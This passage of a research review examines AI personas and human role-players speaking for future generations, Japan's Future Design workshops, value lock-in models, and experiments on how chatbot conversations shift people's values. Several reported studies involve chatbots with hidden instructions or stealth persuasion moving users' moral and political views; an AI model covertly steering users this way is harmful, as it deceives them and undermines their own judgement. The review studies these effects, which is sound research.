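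The interaction task should show what happens when an AI system learns from people it has influenced, but the published pseudocode trains the system on the original century models instead of on those people. If the experiments worked that way, the AI system influenced the simulated people but they did not influence it in return. At every step, the simulated people also move toward the next century's real values, whatever the AI system does, and those values are not available for a century that has not happened.

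### Work on the benchmark since 2024

Nobody appears to have published new scores on ProgressGym in 2025 or 2026. The researchers set up a public leaderboard to attract better algorithms, though their *ProgressGym* page on Hugging Face lists some of its functions as under construction. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the code in May 2025, the last change was from March.

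Lack of funding may be part of the reason. In *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu asked for $10,000 to develop the leaderboard and run it for a month, and for more to hold contests and experiments with human participants, but he raised nothing. He had predicted that the project might fail because the leading AI companies ignored the usable tools it produced, or because it chose the wrong technical path. The same group has since studied feedback between models and opinion more directly.

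*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies the general problem without the historical text. It uses a mathematical model in which social conditions drift slowly or jump suddenly, and people's values have to adapt. Each person has an AI assistant that estimates their values. At each step, the estimate moves a fixed fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. If those values change steadily by v per step, the estimate settles v/λ behind them. With λ at 0.2, that lag is five steps of change, which is a reason for some extrapolation when change is steady.

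However, the model is built on the assumption that society moves in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that an assistant more firmly attached to people's past values might protect those people while their society dismantles human rights.

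## People and AI systems playing future generations in Japanese planning

Planners can also ask living people, instead of a language model, to play the people of 2050. Japanese towns have done this since 2015 using Future Design, a method that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues developed in the early 2010s. The role-players are no better able than a model to predict what people will value in 2050. This makes Future Design a good comparison for simulated future people, because any benefit it has must come from something other than information about future values.

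Saijo (2025) argues in *Future design* that markets and elections neglect future people, who have neither money nor votes. He wants to strengthen "futurability", his term for a person's capacity to be glad to give something up now so that later generations can live well. Economists who design institutions usually take people's preferences as given, but Saijo wants to change them. The method's success therefore depends on whether it changes the preferences of the living participants.

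### A session step by step

Japan's Ministry of Finance, in *はじめてのフューチャー・デザイン* (roughly, "Future Design for beginners"), describes a session of three to four hours for groups of four to six people.

1. The organisers remind everyone what Japan was like in the 1990s, to show how much can change in thirty years.
2. Participants read cards about possible changes, such as shoppers choosing products by their effect on the planet. Each participant picks three cards and writes down what the 2050s are like, as statements of fact.
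3. The group uses these notes to imagine its own town and discusses how people live there.
4. Everyone "travels" to the 2050s, perhaps wearing matching hats or coats. For half an hour they chat as neighbours about what pleases and troubles them. They use the present tense for the 2050s and the past tense for anything earlier.
5. Each person writes to the people of the 2020s about something they did well or a problem they should have prevented.
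6. The participants return to the present and discuss what kind of town they want to leave to future generations.

If the participants are too alike, organisers can hand out role cards. One describes Midori Yamada, who is 33 in 2056, works part-time in a shop and likes a bargain. She wants her son to finish university and become a civil servant. An AI tutor helps him with his homework, but the rest of the description could fit someone living in the 2020s. The guide has already filled in the card's space for her values.

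The rule about tenses helps people stay in character, but it also removes their doubts. In one of the guide's examples, a participant suggests that the world should have met the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals by 2050. The facilitator agrees that the world has now met them all and has set the next ones. The guide also tells staff that participants can't be wrong about anything they invent for the years before the 2050s. This is sensible for a game, but planners need to remember it when they read the messages.

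### The first laboratory experiment

In 2014 Saijo and three colleagues tested the idea on 180 students at Kochi University of Technology. Each group of three students represented a generation, and five generations formed a chain. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share the one it chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). If it took A, both sums fell by 900 yen for the next group, but if it took B, they stayed the same. Four generations that always chose A would receive 9,000 yen in total, while four that always chose B would receive 10,800.

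In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group drew a card telling them to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This person still received a share of the current group's money, so they had a selfish reason to prefer A.

| | No imaginary future person | One imaginary future person |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the sustainable option, B | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Ordinary members who favoured B at the end | 28% | 54% |
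| Average length of discussion | 3.5 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

The second row is the most interesting because it shows that the future person, besides adding a vote for B, made the other two members more likely to favour it, although they had been given no role. The effect appeared mainly in groups where at least one member had scored as less generous in a separate test. When all three were generous, about half the groups chose B with or without a future person.

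The evidence is weaker than it would be from 60 independent groups. There were only twelve chains of groups, and each group could see the choices of earlier groups in its chain on a whiteboard, so one generous group may have influenced the next. The researchers also acknowledge that Japanese students may have done what they thought their professors wanted.

When researchers repeated the experiment in Dhaka, Bangladesh, the imaginary future person had no effect, according to Saijo. About 30% of groups chose the sustainable option with or without one. The researchers then had all three members first choose what they thought the next generation would want from them, then choose again as themselves. If anyone's two choices differed, the group voted. This raised the share of groups choosing the sustainable option to over 80%.

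In Nepal, the share of sustainable choices rose from 64% to 85% when groups had to give reasons for their decision and researchers kept those reasons for later generations. No one played a future person, so planners may not need a simulated one to get people to consider later generations.

These games also avoid the hardest part of consulting future people, which is predicting their values, because everyone knows the next group wants more money. The experiments show that a person speaking for that group can get players to give more weight to a known interest, but they don't test whether that person could discover an unknown one.

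### Residents and officials in Suita

In real planning, interests are harder to identify. In Yahaba, the first town to use Future Design, one group of residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while another group, dressed in traditional festival coats, played residents of 2060. Saijo reports that the first group talked about present problems, such as a shortage of nursing homes, while the second proposed turning a local mountain into a park dedicated to a famous author. In a later session on the water supply, the residents proposed higher water rates, which the town adopted.

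Separate groups can end in deadlock, so many later workshops have had everyone take both roles in turn. *Changes in perception and the effects of personal attributes in decision-making* (Hara, Naya and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop of this kind in Suita, a city of about 370,000 people near Osaka that was preparing an environmental plan. Twenty-four residents and four officials formed six groups and met four times in 2019. In the first session they discussed 2050 and the draft plan as themselves. In the second they judged some of the city's old waste policies, then took the role of residents of 2050. In the last two they invented a history of the years between 2019 and 2050 and chose three policies to recommend to the people of 2019.

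The proposals changed considerably. One of the groups discussing energy recommended education, enjoyable events, subsidies and tax cuts when its members spoke as themselves. When they spoke as residents of 2050, they wanted ambitious targets for renewable energy and about 5% of funds reserved for environmental problems. Another group proposed charging for rubbish collection and spending the money on research, but Hara and colleagues think this may be too great a burden for present residents to accept.

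After each session the participants answered 35 questions. They agreed more strongly after the fourth session than after the first that failing to adopt their policies would lead to a serious crisis, and that their group shared goals for society as a whole. But the same people had met four times by then, and Hara and colleagues accept that growing mutual understanding may explain the agreement about goals. The study had no comparison groups that spent four sessions discussing the plan as themselves.

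The timing of the changes adds to this doubt. Answers to the two questions about which perspective participants had taken changed at once, as expected. Of the other 33 questions, only two showed a clear change after the second session, when the role-play began, compared with nine after the fourth. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of the 33 would show a clear change by chance. The role-play may have needed time to work, or repeated discussion of the same subject may have caused much of the change.

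Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues (2025) ran a similar exercise with policymakers, reported in *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*. Fifteen employees of Suita's Water Works Bureau, in three groups of five, met five times in August and September 2022. Speaking as themselves, they first described the city and its water supply in 2050 and proposed measures for the bureau's next long-term plan. They then examined a decision from about thirty years earlier and wrote advice to the officials who had made it. In the last three sessions they played people living in 2050, and a facilitator reminded them that they were already there if they began predicting what that year would be like.

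| Group | The water supply in 2050, described as themselves | The water supply in 2050, described as residents of that year |
|---|---|---|
| A | Better facilities, fewer employees, no rise in water rates | A privately managed service with smaller facilities and a smart meter in every home |
| B | A more efficient service with more ways to pay | A service that tops up households' own supplies and serves large users such as hospitals |
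| C | Slightly higher rates, new payment plans, a drone watering service | A regional company whose strengthened pipes have survived a huge earthquake |

The descriptions in the right-hand column differ much more from the bureau as it is today. The advice also became more urgent. Group B first proposed closer regional cooperation and staff training, and later told the bureau to speed up its work on earthquake resistance. Hara and colleagues conclude that the role gave the officials a stronger sense of crisis and more concern for how households live.

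They attribute the change mainly to the role, but they think the lesson on past decisions also influenced what followed. Group B had already advised the officials of the 1990s to prepare for earthquakes. A comparison group whose members had the same history lesson and then continued as themselves would help separate the two influences. With only 15 people, all from one bureau, even a clear difference would be hard to generalise.

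### Present minds in future roles

The participants' accounts of 2050 were full of ideas from the 2010s and 2020s, though their discussions did not require accurate predictions. In the environmental workshops, two of the six groups imagined flying cars in Suita, and one of them recommended new rules for drones and flying cars as a priority for the years from 2020. Saijo gives flying cars as an example of the unrealistic futures that young people imagine in ordinary planning, but in these workshops people playing residents of 2050 imagined them.

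The water officials imagined a 2050 with drones, robots, 3D printers and a four-day week. Group A imagined that the world had replaced the Sustainable Development Goals with a set called "SDGs+", a simple extrapolation from a current programme.

So the echo claim and the novelty claim apply to people as well as to models. A Suita official can combine existing ideas in a new way, but has no more access than GPT-4o to an idea that people will first have in 2040. The role-players do know their own city from experience, including things that nobody has written down. An engineer who knows which valves stick can bring that to a discussion of 2050. That knowledge is still about the present, but may be missing from a model's training text.

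If Future Design works, it does so by changing what living people notice and choose. This is the third use described at the start, in which a simulated person prompts others to think further ahead.

### Whether the picture has to be accurate

An inaccurate future can still lead someone to a good question. Group C justified its advice on old pipes by citing its "experience" of the Great Kansai Earthquake of 2035. There may be no earthquake that year, but the pipes are old and Japan has earthquakes, so it is worth asking what one would do to them. Engineers can answer that question by surveying the pipes, without relying on the invented earthquake.

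Accuracy matters more when the invented future changes people's priorities. During the water workshops, participants ranked and scored eight criteria for judging policy. After playing residents of 2050, they gave less weight to the safety and reliability of the supply and more to cost-effectiveness and services for residents. Hara and colleagues suggest this was because participants had imagined households producing or managing much of their own water, so that less depended on the bureau.

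If that picture is wrong, acting on it could hurt people. Suppose, using invented figures, that replacing an old water main costs 1 billion yen. Leaving it in place costs nothing if households have their own water supply by 2050, but 5 billion yen in repairs and lost supply if they still depend on the main. Replacing it is cheaper on average if the chance that they will still depend on it is above 20%. An official who is 70% sure that households will be self-sufficient should therefore replace it. After three sessions of speaking about self-sufficient households as a fact, the same official might feel 90% sure and leave it in place.

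The environmental workshops show some sign of such overconfidence. By the last session, participants agreed more strongly that Suita would be a comfortable place to live in 2050. They had spent three sessions describing the city in that year but had no new evidence about it. They may have meant that it would be comfortable if the city took their advice, but the question did not include that condition.

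Another possible harm is a false mandate. A mayor could announce that "the people of 2050" support a higher water rate, when the support came from today's residents. Those residents have every right to propose it, and their willingness to pay is a good reason to take the proposal seriously. But claiming that future people support it adds no evidence, and it could make opponents seem to be arguing against their own grandchildren.

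The same distinction applies to AI conversations about a person's own future. *Future You* (2024) introduced a web tool that lets people talk with an AI-generated version of their future self, and reports that the conversation reduced anxiety and increased the feeling of connection with that future self. Neither effect requires the imagined life to come true. But lower anxiety is not always an improvement, because a cheerful older self could reassure somebody who has good reason to worry about their savings.

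Researchers could test how much the accuracy of a imagined future matters by giving planning groups different descriptions of 2050. One group might be told that most households have their own water, another that almost none do, and a third might discuss the plan with no description at all. If the first two groups noticed more long-term costs than the third, and noticed much the same ones, the benefit would not depend on the description being accurate. If each of these two groups instead recommended whatever suited its own description, an inaccurate description would lead to wrong recommendations.

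### Generative AI as the future generation

Future Design needs facilitators, preparation and several hours of people's time, which limits how many can take part. Maruyama's *The Transformation of Environmental Ethics through Generative AI* describes a project in which a generative AI system would play the future generations. The project has no published results yet.

Maruyama plans to base the AI's answers on scientific evidence through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The AI would also give participants "emotionally resonant feedback". To measure the effect, the project will compare participants' environmental ethics before and after the conversation and use argument mining, in which software identifies the claims and reasons in what people write or say.

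Retrieval could correct some of role-players' errors. A model with the latest study of Suita's groundwater in its prompt might not assume that every household can drill a well. But no document describes the values of people in 2050, so the model would still have to invent them or take them from present-day text.

The plan to measure a shift in people's ethics is useful but cannot show that the shift is an improvement. Participants might change their minds because they learned how long plastic lasts, or because a child from the future seemed disappointed in them. Giving some participants the same documents without the character could separate these causes. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) uses a similar design for climate messages. It randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual report, an AI-generated letter from a stranger in the future, or one from their own child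 in the future, and planned to compare support for climate policy and donations. Maruyama also intends to examine whether AI should intervene in people's moral judgement at all, and wants AI to support human thought without replacing it.

### A model that speaks for absent people

The closest completed study concerns living people who are absent from the discussion. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested an AI tool at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should meet its climate goals. The students were volunteers who already cared about sustainability, and no staff or local residents took part.

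Students at an earlier assembly had struggled to play assigned characters convincingly, so Fulay and Roy used GPT-4o instead for the new one. The tool recorded and transcribed each small group's conversation for half an hour while the students drafted questions for a panel of experts. It then generated three people whom the decisions might affect, with names, incomes, political leanings and life stories. The students chose one and read what this person disagreed with and thought was missing. They could also ask the tool to write a question from that person's point of view.

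Several of the invented people owned small businesses and worried about the cost of green policies. Two of the questions the students took to the panel were clearly versions of questions these characters had asked. Most of the generated questions did not make the list, and some students found them too general or already covered. The students rated the tool higher for starting discussion about missing perspectives than for its questions.

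Students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability. Fulay and Roy do not credit the tool with this, because the students had been talking with one another all day and there was no comparison group. They suggest that future studies compare the tool with an ordinary role-playing exercise.

The prompt contributed considerably to the disagreement by telling the model to include at least one person with little interest in sustainability and not to make the comments too polite or positive. That was a reasonable way to challenge a group of enthusiasts. But Fulay and Roy decided to include a sceptic, so the sceptic's presence was not a finding about the neighbourhood.

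They did not ask real business owners or university staff whether the characters represented them well. The assembly could easily invite a shopkeeper to read the comments and correct them. A planning office that uses a model to speak for people in 2050 can't make that check, so it has even more reason to treat the comments as prompts for discussion.

### Human and AI role-players compared

A model can play someone no participant would have thought of. The 15 people who imagined Suita's water supply all worked for the water bureau, and a model could have added a dialysis patient or a hotel owner. But one model is a poor substitute for many people, because its characters all come from the same training. GPT-4o personas in earlier tests often gave the same answer fifty times in a row. In the student assembly, the worried small-business owner appeared in more than one group. Human role-players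 also share many assumptions, as the drones and robots show, but each draws on different experiences.

Human role-players also have a stake in the decision. In the laboratory, the person speaking for later groups gave up some of their own money if the group chose B. The residents of Yahaba who proposed higher water rates would have to pay them. A model has no such stake, so its recommendation to sacrifice for the future is weak evidence that the sacrifice is reasonable.

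A model that quotes scientific documents in the voice of 2050 may still carry more authority than it should, because it may sound like both an expert and a victim, which makes it awkward to contradict. Everyone in a workshop knows that the woman in the festival coat is a neighbour, and they can ask her afterwards whether she meant what she said. Human role-players can also gain authority from others, as the students in Kochi may have done by following a card their professors had given them.

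The coats, the tenses and the return to the present remind participants that they are acting. One of the assembly's facilitators suggested borrowing from this by presenting the AI tool openly as role-play, because "roleplay is really normal". The students knew that the tool had invented its characters, but one still wrote that the background details helped to represent "a sort of real person that has a real problem". Another feared that the tool might stifle diverse voices by replacing real participants, and wanted it to list missing points without attributing them to a character.

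Even a list may be more than people need, as suggested by a workshop where EU Policy Lab introduced visitors to AI personas from 2040. Before meeting the personas, visitors examined backpacks that the personas had supposedly left behind, containing unfamiliar objects such as a visor and a piece of silver soap. The objects led to the richest conversations, because visitors had to work out for themselves who might use them. The personas were engaging but left less room for other interpretations, and talking to them sometimes felt like an interrogation.

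To compare these options, researchers could randomly assign planning groups to an ordinary discussion, a human role-player, an AI persona, or a plain list of the points the persona would have made. Engineers and accountants who did not know which method each group had used could count the real long-term costs each plan addressed. The researchers would also ask participants before and after the planning session how sure they were about life in 2050. If the plain list helped as much as the persona and left people less overconfident, planners would have no reason to use the persona.

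## Whether consulting models slows changes in opinion

Saijo designed Future Design to change what living people want. A simulated person from 2050 who mostly repeats present opinion could have the opposite effect, because officials and voters who take the simulation seriously may keep views they would otherwise have dropped. This freezing claim depends on how people respond to the answers, so testing the model's accuracy cannot settle it.

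### How value lock-in became an argument about research participants

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks, including the risk that a model trained on text from one period will preserve that period's norms while society moves on. For example, English speakers used to call any doctor or lawyer "he" by default, but many now use "she" or "they". A model that kept writing "he" would make the older habit more common in what people read.

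Weidinger and colleagues describe two ways language models could slow changes in opinion. First, a program that always picks the most probable next word reproduces only the majority's wording. If 60% of the training text has "he" in some sentence, the program will write "he" every time. Second, people who read the output may adopt its wording in their own writing, which developers then use to train the next model. Weidinger and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and did not measure it. They propose updating models with new text, and cite experiments in which updating a model improved its predictions of later writing, while making it larger did not.

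Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* that value lock-in is a reason not to replace human research participants with models. They reviewed 16 papers, reports and products that explored such replacement, most of them for speed. They objected, for example, that a model trained before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' worries about privacy changed after March of that year, when newspapers reported that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles.

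This differs from the claim made in 2021, although both are called value lock-in. An outdated answer misleads the researcher who relies on it, but it slows changes in public opinion only if people hear it and give it weight. For example, Facebook users became worried in 2018 regardless of what a model would have predicted.

Agnew and colleagues accept that better technology may solve the problem of outdated answers. Their deeper objection is that real participants can refuse, complain and influence what gets built, and lose this power when a simulation replaces them. Many of the adults of 2050 don't have this power yet, but today's teenagers could speak for themselves, and a ministry that interviews a persona instead denies them that chance.

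### A simple model of opinion and a simulated answer

A small calculation shows what the freezing claim requires. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose support for some policy would rise by d percentage points a year if nobody consulted a model. Each year, people also close a fraction w of the gap between their own opinion and the simulated answer. If x is this year's support and a is the simulated answer, then

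next year's support = x + d + w(a − x).

If developers never retrain the model, its answer may stay at m, the level of support at the training cutoff. Support then rises until the pull back towards m, which is w(x − m), equals the yearly drift d. It therefore stops at

x = m + d/w.

With d = 1 and w = 0.1, opinion levels off 10 points above m. After 25 years it has risen 9.3 points, whereas it would have risen 25 if nobody had consulted the model.

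Retraining makes a large difference. Suppose the model's answer always matches public opinion as it was L years ago. If opinion changes by v points a year, the answer is Lv points behind, so v = d − wLv, which gives

v = d/(1 + wL).

For L = 2, opinion moves by 0.83 points a year. It is slower than before but never stops.

The benefit shrinks if the new training text includes the old model's own answers. If a share s of the new answer comes from the previous model's output and the rest comes from people, the effective lag becomes L/(1 − s) years. When half comes from the old model, a two-year lag has the effect of a four-year lag, and opinion moves by 0.71 points a year. Opinion nearly stops moving only when almost all of the answer comes from earlier models.

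Consulting a model that overextends a trend speeds up changes in opinion. If the model's answer is always five points above current support, consulting it adds half a point a year to support.

| The simulated answer | Yearly change in opinion in the long run, in points |
|---|---|
| Nobody consults it | 1.00 |
| Stays at the cutoff level | 0, after opinion has risen 10 points |
| Is two years behind opinion | 0.83 |
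| Is two years behind, and half of it comes from the previous model | 0.71 |
| Is always five points ahead of opinion | 1.50 |

The same answer can first speed up a change in opinion and later slow it down. In a hypothetical case, support would rise by 24 points between 2026 and 2050 without such consultation, but a persona interviewed in 2026 gives an answer only 12 points above that year's level. People who keep consulting the interview reach the 12-point mark in about eight years instead of 12 years, because the answer is ahead of their own views. Once they pass that mark, the answer is behind their views and slows further change, so by 2050 they have moved about 20 points instead of 24.

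Consulting a model can also speed up changes in opinion. Suppose the model is retrained every year and projects the latest yearly change H years ahead. People move towards the projection, which makes the next projection larger. The yearly change then settles at d/(1 − wH), which is 2 points for H = 5. For H = 10 it doesn't settle, and support accelerates until everyone agrees. The forecasts of American attitudes contained both kinds of error, since GPT-3.5 mostly stayed near 2010 opinion and GPT-4o extended a trend that had stopped.

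A model slows changes in opinion only if its answers lag behind current opinion when people consult it, and if people give those answers weight. Opinion would stop changing altogether only if developers also stopped retraining the model, or retrained it almost entirely on its own output.

The calculation treats everyone alike, which exaggerates the danger. If 80% of people never consult the model and ignore those who do, average support will keep rising by at least 0.8 points a year. But the calculation also leaves out the possibility that people may become more certain of their opinions as well as slower to change them, which would make lock-in worse.

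### When a model learns from people it has influenced

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies that growing certainty. In its formal model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every person takes a new, imprecise measurement, adds it to their own running average, and combines this average with the AI system's latest estimate. The system then combines everybody's estimates into a new one and sends it back.

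The trouble is that people treat the system's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own. Someone who leans towards an answer passes that leaning to the system, gets it back as apparent confirmation and becomes more confident. Let N be the number of participants including the AI system, λ₁ the weight the system gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means treating another's estimate as just as trustworthy as one's own. Each trip round the loop multiplies old confidence by

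(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the recycled evidence fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. Above 1, old confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a steady trickle, so errors in the earliest measurements decide where the group ends up. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the group then has no chance of settling on the truth. (Their printed theorem refers to people's private averages, which would approach the truth anyway. This looks like a slip, because their simulations track the combined beliefs.)

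For 100 people and weights of 0.11, one trip multiplies old confidence by 1.21, and ten trips by about 6.7. With weights of 0.09, only 12% of the old confidence is left after ten trips. Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, because 100 people need weights only slightly above 0.1. But they note that trust in each member tends to shrink as a group grows. If the system simply averages people's estimates and their confidence, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so everyone would have to trust the system more than themselves. That is a much stronger requirement.

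The unknown quantity also stays fixed, whereas the claim that consulting models freezes opinions is about opinions that would otherwise have changed, and questions of value may have no true answer. One result still applies, which is that a group above the threshold soon gives almost no weight to new evidence. Such a group would respond slowly if its circumstances changed.

The researchers also tested whether something similar happens in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. The same model also played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four topics, including whether a falling population is good for the young, opinions gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

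The set-up made agreement likely. The instructions presented the authority as an expert and set how far each simulated person trusted it, and the simulated people received no new evidence. The direction of movement also fits poorly with the claim that consulting models freezes opinion. On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, variety disappeared, but the average opinion moved from near 0.5 to near 0.9 before it stopped. Averaging alone would have left it near 0.5, so the shift probably came from GPT-4.1 Nano's own tendencies.

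### Real conversations around changes of model

Qiu and colleagues also looked for a loss of variety in real users' conversations. They analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. Using language models, they extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific ones at the bottom.

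Their main measure of diversity takes two concepts at random and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T / branch size) / log T.

Diversity is 1 when the concepts have nothing in common and 0 when they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shares a branch of a thousand concepts, the diversity is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

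The researchers concentrated on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also examined three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of one of these models. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the six results were statistically significant. The measures also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

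Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version might, for instance, attract different requests because it is better at certain tasks. The analysis also does not show that the new versions had learned from people the old ones had influenced, which the loop requires.

Another problem is that the score measures how varied the subjects are, rather than how varied the opinions are. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate use many of the same concepts, so their argument would score low, while a group that agreed about everything but discussed many subjects would score high. To find out whether opinions have narrowed or are changing more slowly, researchers would need to know what the users believed and compare their beliefs with those of similar people who had not used the model.

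### How far a conversation shifts people's values

Experiments can measure more directly how much weight people give to a model's answers. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied 200 American adults to test whether using a model can unintentionally shift people's values. Participants gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when their partner wants to stay. After each one, they completed a questionnaire about their own values.

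Three groups of 50 discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help with reasoning but not to recommend anything or argue for any value. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

The main score was the importance people gave to personal values, such as independence and achievement, minus the importance they gave to social ones, such as security and caring for others. On a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6, it rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini compared with the fourth group (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change came from participants rating achievement and power as more important, and they did not report caring much less about others.

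The difference had almost vanished after the third dilemma, which took only about six minutes and which everyone handled without AI. The shift may have faded with time, or the new dilemma may have brought other values to mind. Conversation took nearly four minutes longer than reading, so some of the effect may come from extra thinking. Although the three models moved people in the same direction, Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' value rankings or advice became more alike.

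A shift in opinion that lasts a few minutes cannot by itself slow changes in public opinion for decades, but it can influence a decision whose effects last that long. For example, an official might interview a persona from 2050 and choose between two plans the same afternoon. If the official chooses to build a reservoir, people will grow up beside it and may come to approve of it, even if the official's own opinion has changed back a week later.

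### Effects that last for weeks

Conversations have longer-lasting effects when the model argues for something. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o utilitarian principles, which judge actions by their consequences, and gave another version principles based on moral rules. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one version or the other. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.98 standard deviations in utilitarian inclination and 0.90 in inclination towards rules. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.73 and 0.53. However, people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

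In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), 53 people rated how immoral acts were from 1 to 9. A chatbot with hidden instructions then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and averaged 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell by about half a point and stayed down.

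Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which would look much like an effect of the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. Conversations with a neutral chatbot produced no average change, but drifts in high and low ratings could cancel out in that average. If the effect is real, it is a small example of lost variety, because the chatbot moved people towards the middle from both sides.

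Political opinions seem to recover faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. If a yearly interview closed a quarter of the gap between a person's opinion and the answer, and 40% of that change lasted until the next interview, w would be 0.1, as in the illustration. Few people are likely to consult a simulated future person that often or be moved that far, so w is probably much lower for the public.

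Nobody had told Lefevre, the farmer from 2050, to persuade anyone. That matters because *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a clear persuasive effect when researchers instructed models to argue for a side and no detectable effect when they did not. But Lefevre has a point of view, so the closest comparison is probably *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), in which each participant talked with a chatbot that represented the views of a political party's supporters. A single conversation changed participants' attitudes, but the changes did not last.

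The largest test of everyday use, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026), also found little effect. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force people into such conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli 2026) likewise finds no sign that models are as persuasive outside experiments as they are in them.

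This is reassuring about chatbots in general but less so about consultations. A planning office chooses to interview a persona to hear its opinions, so the interview is more like the open conversation than the hidden one. The interview also needs to influence only a few officials to affect a law.

### What keeps opinion moving

The strongest evidence against growing certainty comes from *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, in which an AI system tried to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. Conversations could make people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. In the formal model of lock-in, confidence increases each time round the loop. If real conversations tend to reduce confidence, people should find it easier to change their minds.

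Retraining also works against freezing, but a new model can still be out of date. In the tests by Daryani and colleagues, models' undated answers were on average 4.5 to 7 years out of date. With d = 1 and w = 0.1, lags of that length would slow the change in opinion to between 0.59 and 0.69 points a year. Adding more recent text would help only if it changed the model's answers, and there will always be more old text than text from the past year.

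Competition between companies might help if their models gave different answers, since people who consult several would be pulled in different directions. But models trained on much the same text may share the same outdated opinion. The experiment with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is discouraging because all three moved people's values in nearly the same direction.

A model can also speed change by showing people a minority view they had not considered. In the illustration, this would increase d, the drift that happens anyway. With a two-year lag and w = 0.1, the model's drag divides the speed of change by 1.2, so new arguments that increased d by more than 20% would outweigh it. Planners can encourage this faster change by asking for several personas who disagree. A single persona who always gives the most probable answer would have the opposite effect.

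People change their opinions mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with models, such as living through a drought, losing a job, reading the news or arguing with their children. Even if studies found that consulting models slows changes in opinion, that would not by itself show harm, because a slowdown would be welcome where opinion is getting worse.

### Which conditions anyone has measured for simulated future people

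All the experiments on lasting effects used ordinary chatbots, moral advisers or political persuaders. Nobody appears to have measured how much a persona from 2050 changes people's views of a policy and whether the change lasts a month. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* comes close, but it used letters arguing for climate action rather than interviews. In the experiment with talkie, the 1930 model, people changed their view of the past, but there was no clear difference in how much they reconsidered their own values.

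There is better evidence on whether the answers stay near present opinion, but it is indirect. It comes from forecasts that understated change, and those forecasts were of percentages for past or near dates, not answers from personas in 2050. Researchers can test this directly now by putting the same survey questions to living people and to personas from 2050. The claim that consulting models freezes opinion depends on how far the personas' answers are from today's opinion, so researchers don't need to know whether the answers turn out to be right.

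Nobody seems to know how much text from simulated future people ends up in later models' training data, though the amount is probably tiny so far. But real writing from 2050 does not exist, so interviews like Lefevre's could make up a growing share of what a later model learns about that year. Models could come to learn about 2050 largely from other models' output long before the same was true of the present.

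A planning office could easily test the most important missing condition, the weight people give to the answers. It would record officials' opinions on a policy, then randomly assign them to interview a persona from 2050, read a current opinion survey or do neither. Some personas would favour the policy and others would oppose it. If officials moved towards the view of the persona they had met, and were still closer to it six months later, that would show they gave real weight to its answers. If they moved just as far after reading the survey, the persona would pose no more danger than an ordinary opinion poll.
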